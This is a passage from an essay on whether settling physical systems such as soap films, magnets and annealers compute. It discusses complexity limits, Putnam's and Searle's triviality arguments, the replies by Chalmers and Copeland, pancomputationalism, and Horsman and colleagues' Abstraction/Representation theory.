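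The results from real machines are mixed. In 2025, Humberto Munoz-Bauza and Daniel Lidar reported that a D-Wave annealer with error suppression found low-energy states of certain spin glasses with better scaling than the best ordinary heuristic (a method that often works well but comes with no guarantee) they compared it with. The advantage held for states at least 1% above the minimum, and they noted that annealers had not yet shown an advantage in finding exact ground states. D-Wave's best-known speed claim that year was about simulating magnetic materials, not about optimisation. In a Max-Cut test, the optical machine built by Sevenants and colleagues came within 1% of the best cut on record, which ordinary programs had found.

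A prototype that succeeds on small problems may still fail on large ones, because it can need far more of some resource that nobody is measuring. The makers of "memcomputing" devices said they could solve, in a single step, the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Their machine generates waves whose frequencies encode the sums of all possible subsets, and the operator looks for the target's frequency. Aaronson calculates in *Memrefuting* that with 1,000 numbers, the operator would have to distinguish frequencies to about one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and each wave would carry only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the signal. He holds that all such proposals "smuggle the exponentiality" into some resource that nobody has counted. That resource is precision in memcomputing and the time needed to reach the lowest energy in soap films.

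### What complexity theory rules out

Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, so we cannot use it to rule out a physical system that solves NP-hard problems fast. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he believed P ≠ NP but did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The closest result so far is Anthropic's proof of an algebraic counterpart, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains.

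Calling a problem NP-hard does not mean it needs exponential time either. Many results in the field used to depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have the value specified for it. According to the hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT takes time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c greater than 0.

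Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows as n log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. Fortnow stresses that OpenAI's algorithm covers 3-SAT and its close relatives but gives nothing new for subset sum or the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a list of cities). The best methods for those two still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2ⁿ steps.

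The refutation makes no difference to solving problems in practice. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will ever beat the standard method in practical 3-SAT programs.

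Those programs often work well because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, not every case. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, programs may still handle the problems people care about well. Likewise, NP-hardness alone cannot show that a particular film or annealer will fail on a particular problem. The evidence that films and annealers get stuck comes from the mechanics of energy barriers and from experiments.

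Aaronson would go further and use the hardness of these problems as a guide to physics. He suggests that the impossibility of solving them efficiently by any physical means might one day have the same status as the second law of thermodynamics, so that any theory that allowed efficient solutions would be suspect for that reason alone. This is a reasonable bet, but it assumes more than P ≠ NP, which is itself unproved and does not cover quantum machines.

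### Does a stuck system still compute?

A film that stops at 5.36 when the shortest network has length 5 could still be computing, since many ordinary programs also miss the right answer. Aaronson lists several standard heuristics for 3-SAT, including simulated annealing, that solve some instances quickly but easily get stuck on others. *An Evolver program for weighted Steiner trees* (Botelho, Zampirolli and Ramos Batista, 2020) presents a 183-line program that imitates a soap film as it detaches from connected pins and settles into a stable shape. The program returns networks that are nearly the shortest, and a laptop running it is undoubtedly computing. The film can give different networks on different dips, but this doesn't distinguish it from a computer either, since the results of programs that use random numbers also vary between runs.

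How much an imperfect answer matters depends on the problem. A cable route that is 7% too long may be good enough, but a near miss is useless to someone who needs two groups of numbers with exactly equal sums. If the machine gets stuck, they might conclude that no equal split exists. The film is sometimes better and sometimes worse than a simple program that repeatedly adds the shortest link between two separate parts of the network. For the hexagon, the program gives five sides with a total length of 5, which is shorter than the most common film on 0.80-millimetre pins. For the square, it gives a length of 3, while the film can reach 2.73.

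Hopfield's memory works only because it can settle into a nearby local energy minimum instead of the lowest-energy state. If it always reached the lowest-energy state, it would return the same pattern, or that pattern's mirror image, whatever it was asked to recall. So computing by settling does not always require reaching the ground state.

The comparison with heuristic programs removes an objection, but it does not show that the film computes. When a laptop running a heuristic returns a network that is too long, it has still carried out every instruction in its program, and the output is correct because the program does not guarantee the shortest network. To say the same of the film, we need to identify an abstract computation that it carries out even when it stops at 5.36.

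A local search is the natural candidate. It starts with some network, moves each junction towards the point where the pulls on it balance, merges or splits junctions when that shortens the network, and stops when no small change would shorten it further. Experiments can count against this description. It does not fit Aaronson's triangles, the films that left out a peg, or the films that thick pins held in place, but it fits well when the pins are thin and the solution has no bubbles.

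People called the soap film a computer long before Bringsjord and Taylor made their claim. In 1976 Cyril Isenberg published "The Soap Film: An Analogue Computer". American Scientist (2012) reprinted one of the letters about it, in which the writer called his comments on the shortest-network problem misleading. Isenberg could have accepted every correction about shortest networks and kept his title by saying that the film computes balanced networks instead.

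The rock in the crevice can also be described as doing a local search, since it moved downhill until no spot nearby was lower. Hardly anyone wants to say that the rock computed, but the reason cannot be that it got stuck, because the film gets stuck too. Reaching the lowest point would not be enough either, because a marble in a smooth bowl reaches its lowest energy every time and few people would call it a computer.

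## If a settling system can be described as computing, is that enough?

On the most generous account of physical computation, a system computes if some rule matches its states to those of a computation, so a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the simple mapping account, a name it takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith.

For the marble, the rule can pair every position on the side of the bowl with "working" and the bottom with "done". If each step lasts long enough for the marble to settle, it goes from "working" to "done" and stays there, like a two-state machine whose only instruction is to make that change. This rule puts infinitely many positions under one label, as most such rules must, because physical systems usually have a continuous range of states, while a digital computation has separate states that can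 be listed. But the simple mapping account doesn't limit which physical states may share a label, and its critics object to this.

### A rock, a magnet and Putnam's proof

Suppose a rock in the morning sun warms from some temperature T to T + 1, then T + 2, then T + 3. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so if its output is wired back to its input and it starts at 0, it goes through 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If we label T and T + 2 as "0" and T + 1 and T + 3 as "1", the rock goes through the same sequence, so on the simple mapping account it implements the gate.

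Hilary Putnam, an early proponent of the account, argued in 1988 that such a labelling always exists. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem* quotes his theorem that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". A finite automaton is an imaginary machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. The theorem is about the simplest kind, which has no inputs or outputs, so each state always leads to the same successor. An open system is one that outside influences can reach, which includes rocks, magnets and nearly everything else.

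Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof step by step. Putnam takes a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and assumes that its total state, down to the last particle, is never exactly the same twice, because radiation and gravity from some natural clock keep changing it slightly. He divides the seven minutes into seven intervals and groups the total states that the rock passes through in each. The groups, s1 to s7, don't overlap because no state repeats.

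Then he picks an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and so goes through ABABABA in seven steps. He defines physical state a as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and physical state b as being in s2, s4 or s6, so the rock goes through abababa. The same proof works for other objects and other automata without inputs. Any such automaton runs through some sequence of states, and Putnam can assign those states to s1, s2 and so on in the same order.

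The same trick makes a cooling magnet compute anything we like. Suppose a hot magnet is cooling in a room at 20 degrees, and its hourly temperature readings are 80, 50, 35 and 27.5 degrees. A machine that multiplies 2 by 3 by adding 2 three times goes through the states (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4) and (0, 6), where the first number is how many additions remain and the second is the total so far. If we label the four temperatures with these states in order, the magnet has multiplied 2 by 3. If we label them (3, 0), (2, 5), (1, 10) and (0, 15) instead, the same cooling has multiplied 5 by 3. With more readings and labels, the magnet could replay a recorded game of chess.

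Settling makes it especially easy to label a system's physical states as the steps of a program. A cooling body never returns to an earlier temperature, so no reading needs two labels. When it has almost stopped cooling, it can keep its last label, just as a finished program keeps its output on the screen. The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss had earlier pointed out that so much goes on in a pail of water that its microscopic events might, by chance, match a human being's program for a short time. Putnam's proof doesn't depend on chance, because the labels can always be chosen to fit.

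If the proof is right, we learn nothing about a magnet by saying that it multiplies 2 by 3. There would also be no point in building machines that compute by settling, since any lump of metal would already perform the same computations. *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) treats the theorem as a challenge to the whole field of computing with unusual materials, and asks which automaton a given system naturally implements.

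Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs. He held that a system must respond to inputs with the right outputs, but that any system that does so implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers gives the example of two machines that always output 0. The first does nothing else, while the second checks whether its input is a prime number and then outputs 0 regardless. By Putnam's argument, any system that implements one also implements the other, although the second does far more work.

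### Searle's deeper complaint

Searle reached a similar conclusion about his wall and WordStar, but he does not think the ease of finding a match is the main problem. He compares computers with carburettors, which can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because they have to produce a particular physical effect. A computer could be made of pigeons, because it only needs something that people can treat as 0s and 1s, and people can treat anything that way.

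Searle concedes that a tighter definition of computation, such as one that required the right causal relations between states, could probably rule out the claim that a wall is running the word processor WordStar. He thinks this would not help, because someone would still have to assign the 0s and 1s. He allows that scientists might find a pattern of events in his brain that matched the text editor vi, but says it would count as a computation only if someone interpreted it as one. People might likewise find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but nothing functions as a chair until somebody uses it or regards it as one.

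In *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, Preston finds Searle's terms problematic but keeps what he takes to be the important point, that a device is a digital computer because some person has assigned labels to its internal states. He adds that such devices do literally compute. On this view, a laptop is a computer partly because people label its voltages, much as a piece of paper is a banknote partly because people accept it.

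Restrictions on labelling can answer Putnam, because his proof depends on being able to use any labels at all. They can also answer Searle only if a pattern that meets every restriction is already a computation, and not just something a person could use as one.

### Labels written in advance

The philosopher Jack Copeland turned Searle's remark about the wall into a precise claim, "Searle's Theorem", and then explained what was wrong with it. *Do Walls Compute After All?* (Scheutz, 1998) describes how the proof works. Someone runs WordStar on a real computer and records the contents of every register, the small stores where its processor holds numbers. They then pair parts of the wall with the registers, moment by moment, so that the wall matches the record.

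Copeland objects that the computer did all the computing. The labels for the wall were made afterwards and work only for the period covered by the record, so he requires labels that are fixed before the system runs. Our magnet example has the same problem. Someone had to work out the multiplication before they could label the magnet's temperatures with (2, 2), (1, 4) and (0, 6), so reading the answer off the magnet tells them nothing new.

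The three-magnet gate passes this test because up means 1 and down means 0 for every input, and the engineer can set the inputs without knowing the output. But the rock can also pass if an observer declares at dawn that even temperatures count as 0 and odd ones as 1. If the rock then warms by one degree per step, it alternates between 0 and 1. Copeland's ban rules out the claim that the wall runs WordStar, but excluding the rock requires another condition.

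### What would have happened

Copeland's other requirement is that the labels must also hold for what would have happened if things had gone differently, so it is not enough for a system to have gone through the right states once. Chalmers requires the same and makes this the centre of his reply to Putnam.

The rock fails here because, if a cloud covers the sun, its temperature may stay the same and a 0 is followed by another 0. The sun, not the rock's even temperature, causes each change of label. Putnam argued that each of the rock's states causes the next. Chalmers replies that this argument uses information about everything that will strike the rock during the next interval. Someone with that information can predict the rock's next state, but the present state alone doesn't guarantee it.

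Chalmers also points out that Putnam's labels cover only one run of the automaton. Suppose the automaton alternates between A and B on that run, but its rules also take C to D and D to E. The rock was never in a state labelled C, so nothing about it corresponds to that part of the automaton's structure.

The three-magnet gate passes, because its energy function makes z settle correctly for every setting of x and y, whichever way z starts. But heat sometimes flips z into the wrong state. Chalmers asks that the right transition follow in all situations, "or perhaps most", so it is unclear how hot the gate can get before it stops being an AND gate.

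The cooling magnet is harder to dismiss than the rock. In a room that stays at 20 degrees, a magnet at 50 degrees will be at 35 an hour later, however it reached 50. So its labels would still hold if things had gone differently, at least for the four states of a machine that only multiplies 2 by 3. Chalmers noticed this weakness and repaired Putnam's proof himself, showing that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. A clock is anything that reliably goes through a sequence of states, as the cooling magnet does. A dial is anything that stays in whatever position someone puts it, such as a mark scratched in one of several places.

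To make the magnet multiply 2 by 4 as well, we scratch a second mark on it. Its temperatures carry the old labels with the first mark and stand for (4, 0), (3, 2), (2, 4), (1, 6) and (0, 8) with the second. Each further starting point needs another mark. All the labels now follow the rule, whichever state the magnet is in.

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to matter, because each one only goes through a fixed sequence of states. Once a machine has inputs, its next state depends on both its input and its current state. The magnet cannot implement such a machine, because it cools from 50 to 35 degrees whatever numbers are to be added. The gate can implement one because z depends on x and y.

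Scheutz thinks Copeland's two requirements are still too weak. He treats the boundary of an ordinary object as its input and its interior as its internal state, then labels both, step by step, to match an automaton. He argues that the labelling is not done after the fact, because his procedure works for any string of inputs. He adds that the labels exist only for the input that actually arrives, so the requirement about other inputs has nothing to apply to. This last step is unconvincing, because Copeland and Chalmers object to labellings that don't cover other inputs.

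Scheutz's better point is that real computers don't behave correctly under all conditions either. A desktop PC stops working properly in a strong magnetic field. Anyone who appeals to what a system would have done under other conditions therefore has to say which conditions count as normal. He concludes that nobody yet had an adequate theory of implementation, not that Searle was right about walls.

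Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to what would have happened, at least for minds. He argues that, over a limited time, any open system can go through the same sequence of states as an automaton running on a particular input. If z is glued in the up position, for example, the glued gate and a working gate are in the same state when x and y are both 1, and both give the right answer. They differ only in what would happen if someone turned x to 0. It seems right to say that the glued gate isn't an AND gate, just as a stopped clock doesn't tell the time when it happens to be correct. Bishop's objection is strongest for consciousness, because it is much less obvious that an unused connection could affect whether a system is conscious.

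### Parts that affect one another

Chalmers found that trivial implementations are possible even when the automaton takes inputs. Suppose a system keeps a complete record of every input it has received. Each history of inputs then leaves it in a different physical state, and we can label that state with the state the automaton would have reached after the same history. If the system also has a dial, it implements every automaton whose outputs match its own. The machine that always outputs 0 would then test for primes after all, if it had a recorder and a dial. Chalmers admits that this is hard to believe.

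His solution is to require the parts to match as well as the whole. He describes a kind of automaton whose state is a list of values, one for each part. A rule determines how each part's next value depends on the others and on the input. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the regions must affect one another as the rule specifies. This is what he means by a causal structure that mirrors the computation.

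The gate has this structure because each of its three magnets has its own location, and x and y act on z through the couplings. The wall does not run WordStar, because nothing in it corresponds to the way one register of a computer changes another. The rock that imitates the NOT gate also lacks this structure, because it has only one temperature, which the sun changes.

A system that only records its history can still be described as computing, but each part would have to record what every other part had been doing. In a system of three parts, each record would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, and it would soon be too large to fit in the known universe.

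Chalmers considers his account unfinished. He believes that such gigantic systems should not count as computing, even in principle, and suggests requiring a single kind of mechanism behind each transition, but he does not work this out. The demand for separate regions may also be too strict. An ordinary computer moves data around its memory as it runs, so a single variable may not stay in one place. Godfrey-Smith suggests requiring that physical states with the same label resemble one another. The rock's even temperatures fail this test, because each is closer to an odd temperature than to the next even one.

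### Everything computes something

These restrictions defeat unlimited pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system performs every computation, but not limited pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system performs at least one. The marble in the bowl, for example, passes every test so far for a computation with two states and one instruction. Its labels are fixed in advance, it would reach the bottom from anywhere on the side, and its weight and the shape of the bowl take it there. Chalmers accepts such cases, and the simplest he mentions is an automaton with a single state, which every system implements.

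Copeland hoped to avoid the conclusion by arguing that a computer needs an architecture, meaning a set of basic operations, and an algorithm that uses them. He challenged people who think the solar system computes its own motion to say what its architecture and algorithm are. The solar system has no registers, so shifting a register's digits to the right cannot be one of its basic operations.

Campbell and Yang (2019), in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, show how the solar system can be described as computing. They imagine a ring of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, that all change together according to rules that can take every cell into account. They describe the Earth's position with a set of rulers divided into bars, every other one positive, with finer bars on each successive ruler. Each ruler has a cell, which contains a 1 if the Earth lies beside a positive bar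 and a 0 otherwise. The Earth's position might be written as 110000, and its position one step later as 011000. With more rulers, the cells can describe every planet and moon to any precision, and the rules turn each description into the next.

Astronomers can write these rules in advance because they can predict where the planets will be. The rules would still hold if something moved the planets to different positions. So by Copeland's requirements, the solar system computes. Copeland could reply that the ring of cells is programmable and the solar system is not. Campbell and Yang answer that the line between a machine's fixed architecture and its changeable program is a convention. A switch might stay off because someone welded it, padlocked it or labelled it "do not touch", or because the operators agreed to leave it alone.

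The same recipe works for a soap film, with rulers measuring the positions of its junctions. But the recipe has a weakness that Campbell and Yang do not dwell on. However fine the rulers are, two slightly different positions can have the same digits and later move apart, so no rule for the digits can predict both correctly. This matters less for systems that settle, because nearby starting points usually end in the same valley, but it does matter for the film on a square, where a tiny difference can decide which of the two shortest networks forms.

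*Review of Physical Computation* reports Gualtiero Piccinini's objection that limited pancomputationalism erases the distinction between systems that compute and systems that don't. If the marble computes, it is hard to see why building a computer should take so much skill. Campbell and Yang reply that explaining how people ordinarily use the word "compute" is a separate project from explaining the kind of computation that matters in computational theories of mind. They agree that their view is useless for the first project, but they see no harm in counting rocks and planets as computing for the second.

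Limited pancomputationalists can add that the interesting question is which computation a system performs. A marble and a laptop both compute, but the laptop's computation has vast numbers of states and responds to what someone types. This reply works, but if everything computes, the claim that the brain computes is no more informative than the claim that it has a temperature. To be informative, a theory that says the brain computes has to specify the details of the computation.

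A scientist can describe a galaxy as a grid of cells that update in steps, and each choice of cell size and step length gives a different computation. The galaxy seems to perform them all at once. Pancomputationalists can accept this, or they can look for one description that is more basic than the rest. *Pancomputationalism and the Computational Description of Physical Systems* (Anderson and Piccinini, 2017) sorts versions of pancomputationalism by how much they require of a description. Anderson and Piccinini later added that, even for a computer chip, a computational description leaves out most of the interactions among the microscopic parts. Their own robust mapping account sets a stricter standard, which concerns the information that physical states carry.

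Some philosophers are not troubled by unlimited pancomputationalism. *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism* argues that computational descriptions need not be trivial even if many of them are true of the same system, because there can be principled reasons for choosing one kind over another. This is plausible as an account of scientific practice, since an engineer has good reasons to describe the three magnets as an AND gate rather than a chess game. But if those reasons come from what the engineer wants to explain or build, this reply concedes much to Searle.

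### Is the universe made of computation?

Ontic pancomputationalism, a bolder view that comes from physics, holds that everything computes because the universe is itself computational. Bringsjord and Taylor relied on a version of it when they used soap films to argue that P = NP. The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse and the physicist Edward Fredkin proposed that the universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each have a few possible states and change in discrete steps according to their neighbours' states. In such a universe, nothing would vary continuously at the smallest scale, not even space and time.

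Richard Feynman pointed out that ordinary cells have trouble reproducing quantum behaviour. The physicist Seth Lloyd therefore describes the universe as a quantum computer, whose basic units can be in combinations of 0 and 1. John Wheeler's slogan for the general idea was "it from bit", meaning that physical things come from answers to yes-or-no questions.

The view combines an empirical claim with a claim about what exists. The empirical claim is that some computational description fits physics exactly. Experiments could in principle test this for Zuse's grid, but so far there is little evidence for it. The quantum version may just restate quantum mechanics in new vocabulary, in which case no experiment could favour it over quantum mechanics. The other claim is that the physical world consists of computation. Critics object that nobody has explained how purely computational states could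 have causes and effects. Wheeler thought the basic elements were abstract and had no location, but then it is hard to see how they could make a magnet flip.

Piccinini and Anderson, in *Ontic Pancomputationalism*, explain that on this view each physical system performs one fundamental computation, which is its entire nature. This would solve the problem of the galaxy with too many descriptions, but it would not settle the argument about soap films. The film's fundamental computation would be an enormous number of tiny updates at a scale far below atoms, and the rock's would be the same kind of thing. It would still be an open question whether the film also computes a short network.

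Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, asks whether the idea is a theory or a metaphor. He imagines a ball that bounces and finally comes to rest, while somebody remarks that it is all computation. The remark could mean that bouncing is nothing but computation, that a computational theory can explain everything the ball does, or only that describing the ball this way is useful.

Müller objects to the claim that bouncing is nothing but computation because very different things can carry out the same computation. If computation fixed all the physical facts, two systems that performed the same computation would be physically the same. An AND gate made of magnets would be identical to one made of transistors, and a computer that reproduced a hurricane's computation would produce a hurricane. A defender could reply that a weather model shares only a rough description with the storm, and that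 a copy of the storm's fundamental computation would be a hurricane. But nobody has written down or run such a computation.

Müller also doubts that a computational theory could explain everything, because several formal descriptions usually fit the same process and nothing in the process determines which is right. He keeps only the metaphor, which he considers valuable as long as people don't mistake it for a theory.

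In *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Müller, 2009), the philosopher and computer scientist Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic defends the stronger view against Müller. They discuss seven claims, which run from "the universe is a computer" down to the claim that we can describe processes as if they were computations. She accepts the first six and changes the last, so that computation is a model of these processes rather than a metaphor for them. She argues that physicists learn a great deal by modelling an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, and that science is supposed to look for universal theories, as atomism was. Müller answers that the case for pancomputationalism rests on its elegance and reach, which other all-embracing views can also have. He also asks what something would have to be like in order not to compute. Atomists could answer the equivalent question, because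 their theory implied that elements combine in fixed proportions, and experiments could have shown that they don't.

Witte (2026), in *Computation as Organisation*, also identifies computation with something matter does, but she tries to define it so that most matter does not compute. For her, a system computes when it is organised so that important relations between its parts survive disturbances or recover from them. Her example is a slime mould cell that crawls towards a chemical signal and keeps its direction over a huge range of concentrations. When the signal becomes too strong for the cell to detect a difference in it between its two ends, the relation breaks down and, on her account, the computation stops.

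Witte rejects pancomputationalism and instead proposes an experimental test, which is to disturb the system and see what recovers. The test may not exclude as much as she hopes, because settling is a way of recovering. A gently nudged soap film returns to its 120-degree angles, a marble rolls back to the bottom of its bowl, and the three-magnet gate corrects a flipped output. Witte also requires a flow of energy to sustain the organisation. That might exclude the marble, since a bowl keeps its shape without a flow of energy, but it would exclude the gate as well. She acknowledges that her account does not say where one organised system ends and the next begins, and that there will be borderline cases.

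### What a defender of description must accept

If any matching description is enough, then the cooling magnet multiplies both 2 by 3 and 5 by 3 in the same three hours, and we learn nothing about a system from the claim that it computes. Almost everyone who wants the claim to be informative therefore adds restrictions like Copeland's and Chalmers's, which rule out describing the magnet as playing chess or the wall as running a word processor.

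The restricted view still has consequences that many people will find odd. The marble computes, and so does the soap film the child made for its colours. That film computes exactly what the engineer's does, because the same labels fit both. A film that leaves out a peg correctly carries out some other computation rather than making a mistake, just as a faulty calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 2 would be computing some function other than addition.

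The defender also has to decide how long a step lasts, which conditions count as normal, how reliable a gate must be and where one part ends and another begins, and the physics does not obviously determine these choices. Chalmers replies that choosing a description does not change the facts. An observer may be free to decide whether to describe three magnets as a gate, but once they have said exactly what they mean, it is either true or false that z follows x and y.

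Searle can accept all of that. He never denied that there are real patterns in nature, only that a pattern is a computation before anyone treats it as one. For the three magnets, he and Chalmers can agree on the energy of all eight states and on where z will settle for every input. They can also agree that nothing similar is true of the rock. They still disagree about whether the magnets compute when nobody has any use for the answer.

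## Does a system compute only when someone uses it to solve a problem?

Horsman and colleagues argue that the three magnets compute only when someone has a use for the answer. They later named their account Abstraction/Representation theory, and its main idea comes from how physicists test their theories.

### Two routes to one answer

The theory starts from a diagram with physical things along the bottom and abstract descriptions along the top. Suppose a physicist wants to test whether a soap film between three thin pegs forms the shortest network connecting them. She sets the pegs 3, 4 and 5 centimetres apart. The pegs belong at the bottom left of the diagram, and her description of them as three points at those distances belongs at the top left.

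The top right corner is a description of the finished film, and she can reach it by two routes. Along the top, she calculates that the shortest network has one junction and a total length of √(25 + 12√3), or about 6.77 centimetres. Along the bottom, she dips the pegs, lets the film settle and measures 6.8 centimetres. The two results differ by less than half a millimetre, and if that is close enough, the theory has passed the test. Mathematicians say that a diagram "commutes" when both routes lead to the same place. Horsman and colleagues require only that it commute within a tolerance, ε, which depends on the purpose. They expect a student's laboratory exercise to need less precision than the search for the Higgs boson.

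Reading the result also relies on theory, because the physicist has to trust her measuring instruments. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, which are very light particles, had travelled faster than light. The cause was a faulty cable connection, not a flaw in relativity, and it had made the recorded arrival times wrong.

After enough successful tests, people no longer need to both calculate the result and dip the pegs. A physicist who only calculates is predicting what the film will do, while someone who only dips the pegs is computing. Suppose an engineer has to join three towns that are 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart. He lets a centimetre stand for a kilometre, sets the pegs, dips them and measures 6.8 centimetres of film. He concludes that he needs 6.8 kilometres of road, less than the 7 kilometres along the two shorter sides. He has used the film to get from a problem on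 paper to an answer on paper.

Horsman, Kendon and Stepney (2018), in *Abstraction/Representation Theory and the Natural Science of Computation*, compare computing with science and engineering in this way:

| | Starts from | Aims at | What people change if the mismatch is too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | a physical system | an abstract description | the description |
| Engineering | an abstract specification | a physical object | the object |
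| Computing | an abstract problem | an abstract answer | the computer |

Astronomers revise their prediction if a planet strays from the orbit they predicted, but someone whose calculator shows 5 for 2 + 2 concludes that the calculator is wrong, not arithmetic.

A system has to meet four requirements before anyone can use it as a computer. People must have a tested theory of the device that they trust, and a representation, which is a rule for encoding inputs and decoding outputs. The device must have at least one basic operation that turns inputs into outputs. The theory, the representation and the operation must also fit together, so that running the device gives the same answer as the abstract calculation, within the tolerance. The AND gate made of three magnets meets all four requirements. Its energy function is the theory, up for 1 and down for 0 is the representation, and the settling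 of z is the operation. When the magnets are cold, z settles to the correct value often enough to meet the last requirement.

Some of the encoding happens outside the machine. To split a restaurant bill of £93.47 between seven people, someone turns the problem into a division, presses the keys, reads 13.352857 and says everyone owes £13.36. Nothing in the calculator stands for pounds, and the rounding up is part of the decoding. In a machine that settles, the encoding has to specify even more. A quantum annealer goes through the same kind of process whatever the problem, so its couplings have to specify both the program and the data, as the pegs do for the soap film.

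### The same film in a sink and on a desk

Suppose someone lifts the engineer's plates out of a sink full of dishes, and a film forms between the three pegs but bursts before anyone looks at it. The film has the same junction, 120-degree angles and length as the one on the engineer's desk. On this theory it computes nothing, because nobody put a problem into it or read an answer out.

Suppose somebody does notice the film and announces that it has solved the problem of joining three towns. Horsman and colleagues call this a common and unfortunate way of crediting things with computation. People start a process, decide at some point that it has finished, and then look for a computation that would lead from its initial state to its final one. With enough freedom to choose the representation, they can make almost any computation fit, which is how a cooling magnet could be said to multiply 2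 by 3. Like Copeland, Horsman and colleagues want the rule for encoding and decoding fixed in advance, because people have not used a system to predict anything if they need its final state to decide which computation took place.

The case is harder to judge if the engineer finds the film by luck. Suppose he comes across it in the sink, sees that the pegs are 3, 4 and 5 centimetres apart, like the towns on his map, and measures the film to find the road he needs. He uses a rule he already trusts and learns something new, yet nobody encoded his problem in those pegs. A defender of the theory could say that he encoded it by choosing a film whose pegs match the towns, but he would then have done so after the film had settled.

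The engineer can reasonably trust the film with three thin pegs, because only one network balances the forces, but not with six, as experiments by Aaronson and by Dutta and colleagues show. Horsman and colleagues cite Aaronson's results and conclude that the simple theory that the film always reaches its minimum-energy state is wrong. *When does an unconventional substrate compute?*, by Horsman, Stepney and Kendon, describes this kind of failure as a bug that careful engineering would not remove, because the theory behind the device needs correcting.

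People who dip six pegs are therefore engineering if a mismatch leads them to redesign the apparatus, and experimenting if it leads them to revise the theory. They are not computing in either case. So Aaronson was experimenting even on the dips where the film formed the shortest network.

A long record of successes with small problems would not be enough either. Horsman and colleagues warn that theories that only summarise observations, without explaining them, may fail at larger sizes. One of their examples is a liquid crystal display that researchers turned into a computing device by using a search program to find settings that worked. Nobody has a physical model of why those settings work, so nobody can confidently predict what a bigger display would do. Designers of digital chips are better off because they can test each kind of gate and rely on a theory of how gates combine.

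The engineer could still use the film to find some balanced network, not necessarily the shortest. With thin pins and no bubbles, he can trust it to settle into one, and reading off the result would then count as a computation. For this to help much with his roads, he would have to dip many times and keep the shortest result.

### Why the user's presence is a matter of fact

Horsman and colleagues call whatever does the encoding and decoding a computational entity. They think that without one, computing would be no different from ordinary physical change. This sounds like Searle's view that nothing is a computer until somebody treats it as one, and he and they agree that the film in the sink computes nothing. But Horsman and colleagues deny that requiring a computational entity makes computing subjective.

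Their example is a student working out a problem on a calculator. The people watching her don't determine whether she exists or whether she is entering numbers and reading results. If two observers disagree about what she is doing, at least one of them is wrong, and they can look more closely. Many ordinary facts similarly depend on what people do without being matters of opinion. For example, someone is a landlord only if somebody rents from them.

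Evidence about the user can also count against computation. Suppose a cat walks across a keyboard and happens to type a program that solves a differential equation. The hypothesis that the cat was calculating would be a bad one, because nothing else about cats suggests that they can encode a differential equation. The laptop might still be computing for other people, such as the designers who decided which voltages stand for which instructions. The evidence can take years to settle. Biologists argued at length before they accepted that the honeybee waggle dance carries information, but Horsman and colleagues point out that this did not make the answer subjective.

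Horsman and colleagues compare a machine with no one to decode its output to Egyptian hieroglyphs after people had forgotten how to read them and before scholars deciphered the Rosetta Stone. In their view, an inscription in that period was only potentially a communication, and the machine is only potentially a computer. Oddly, this implies that a film that settles at noon has computed if the engineer measures it at one, but not if he forgets about it and it bursts, although the film at noon is the same either way. A defender can reply that "computing" names the whole cycle, including the reading, much as a sale is not complete until the buyer has paid.

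An AI program that used an external calculator for sums would also qualify as a computational entity. People can take part in a computation without being its users. Before electronic machines, "computers" were groups of people who each did small, repetitive parts of a large calculation. Players of some online games help scientists simplify circuits for quantum computers without knowing what the puzzles encode. In both cases the people doing the work are part of the computer, and whoever sets the problem and reads the answer is the computational entity.

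On this view, a protein folding in a cell does not compute unless something encodes a problem in the chain and decodes the result. A biochemist who watches it fold to learn its shape is not computing either, because she starts with a physical thing and wants a description of it. She would be computing if she built a chain to represent some other problem and had good reason to trust the answer.

### Does everything simulate itself?

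Horsman and colleagues reject the claim, sometimes made, that everything simulates itself. If it were true, the film in the sink would compute at least its own shape.

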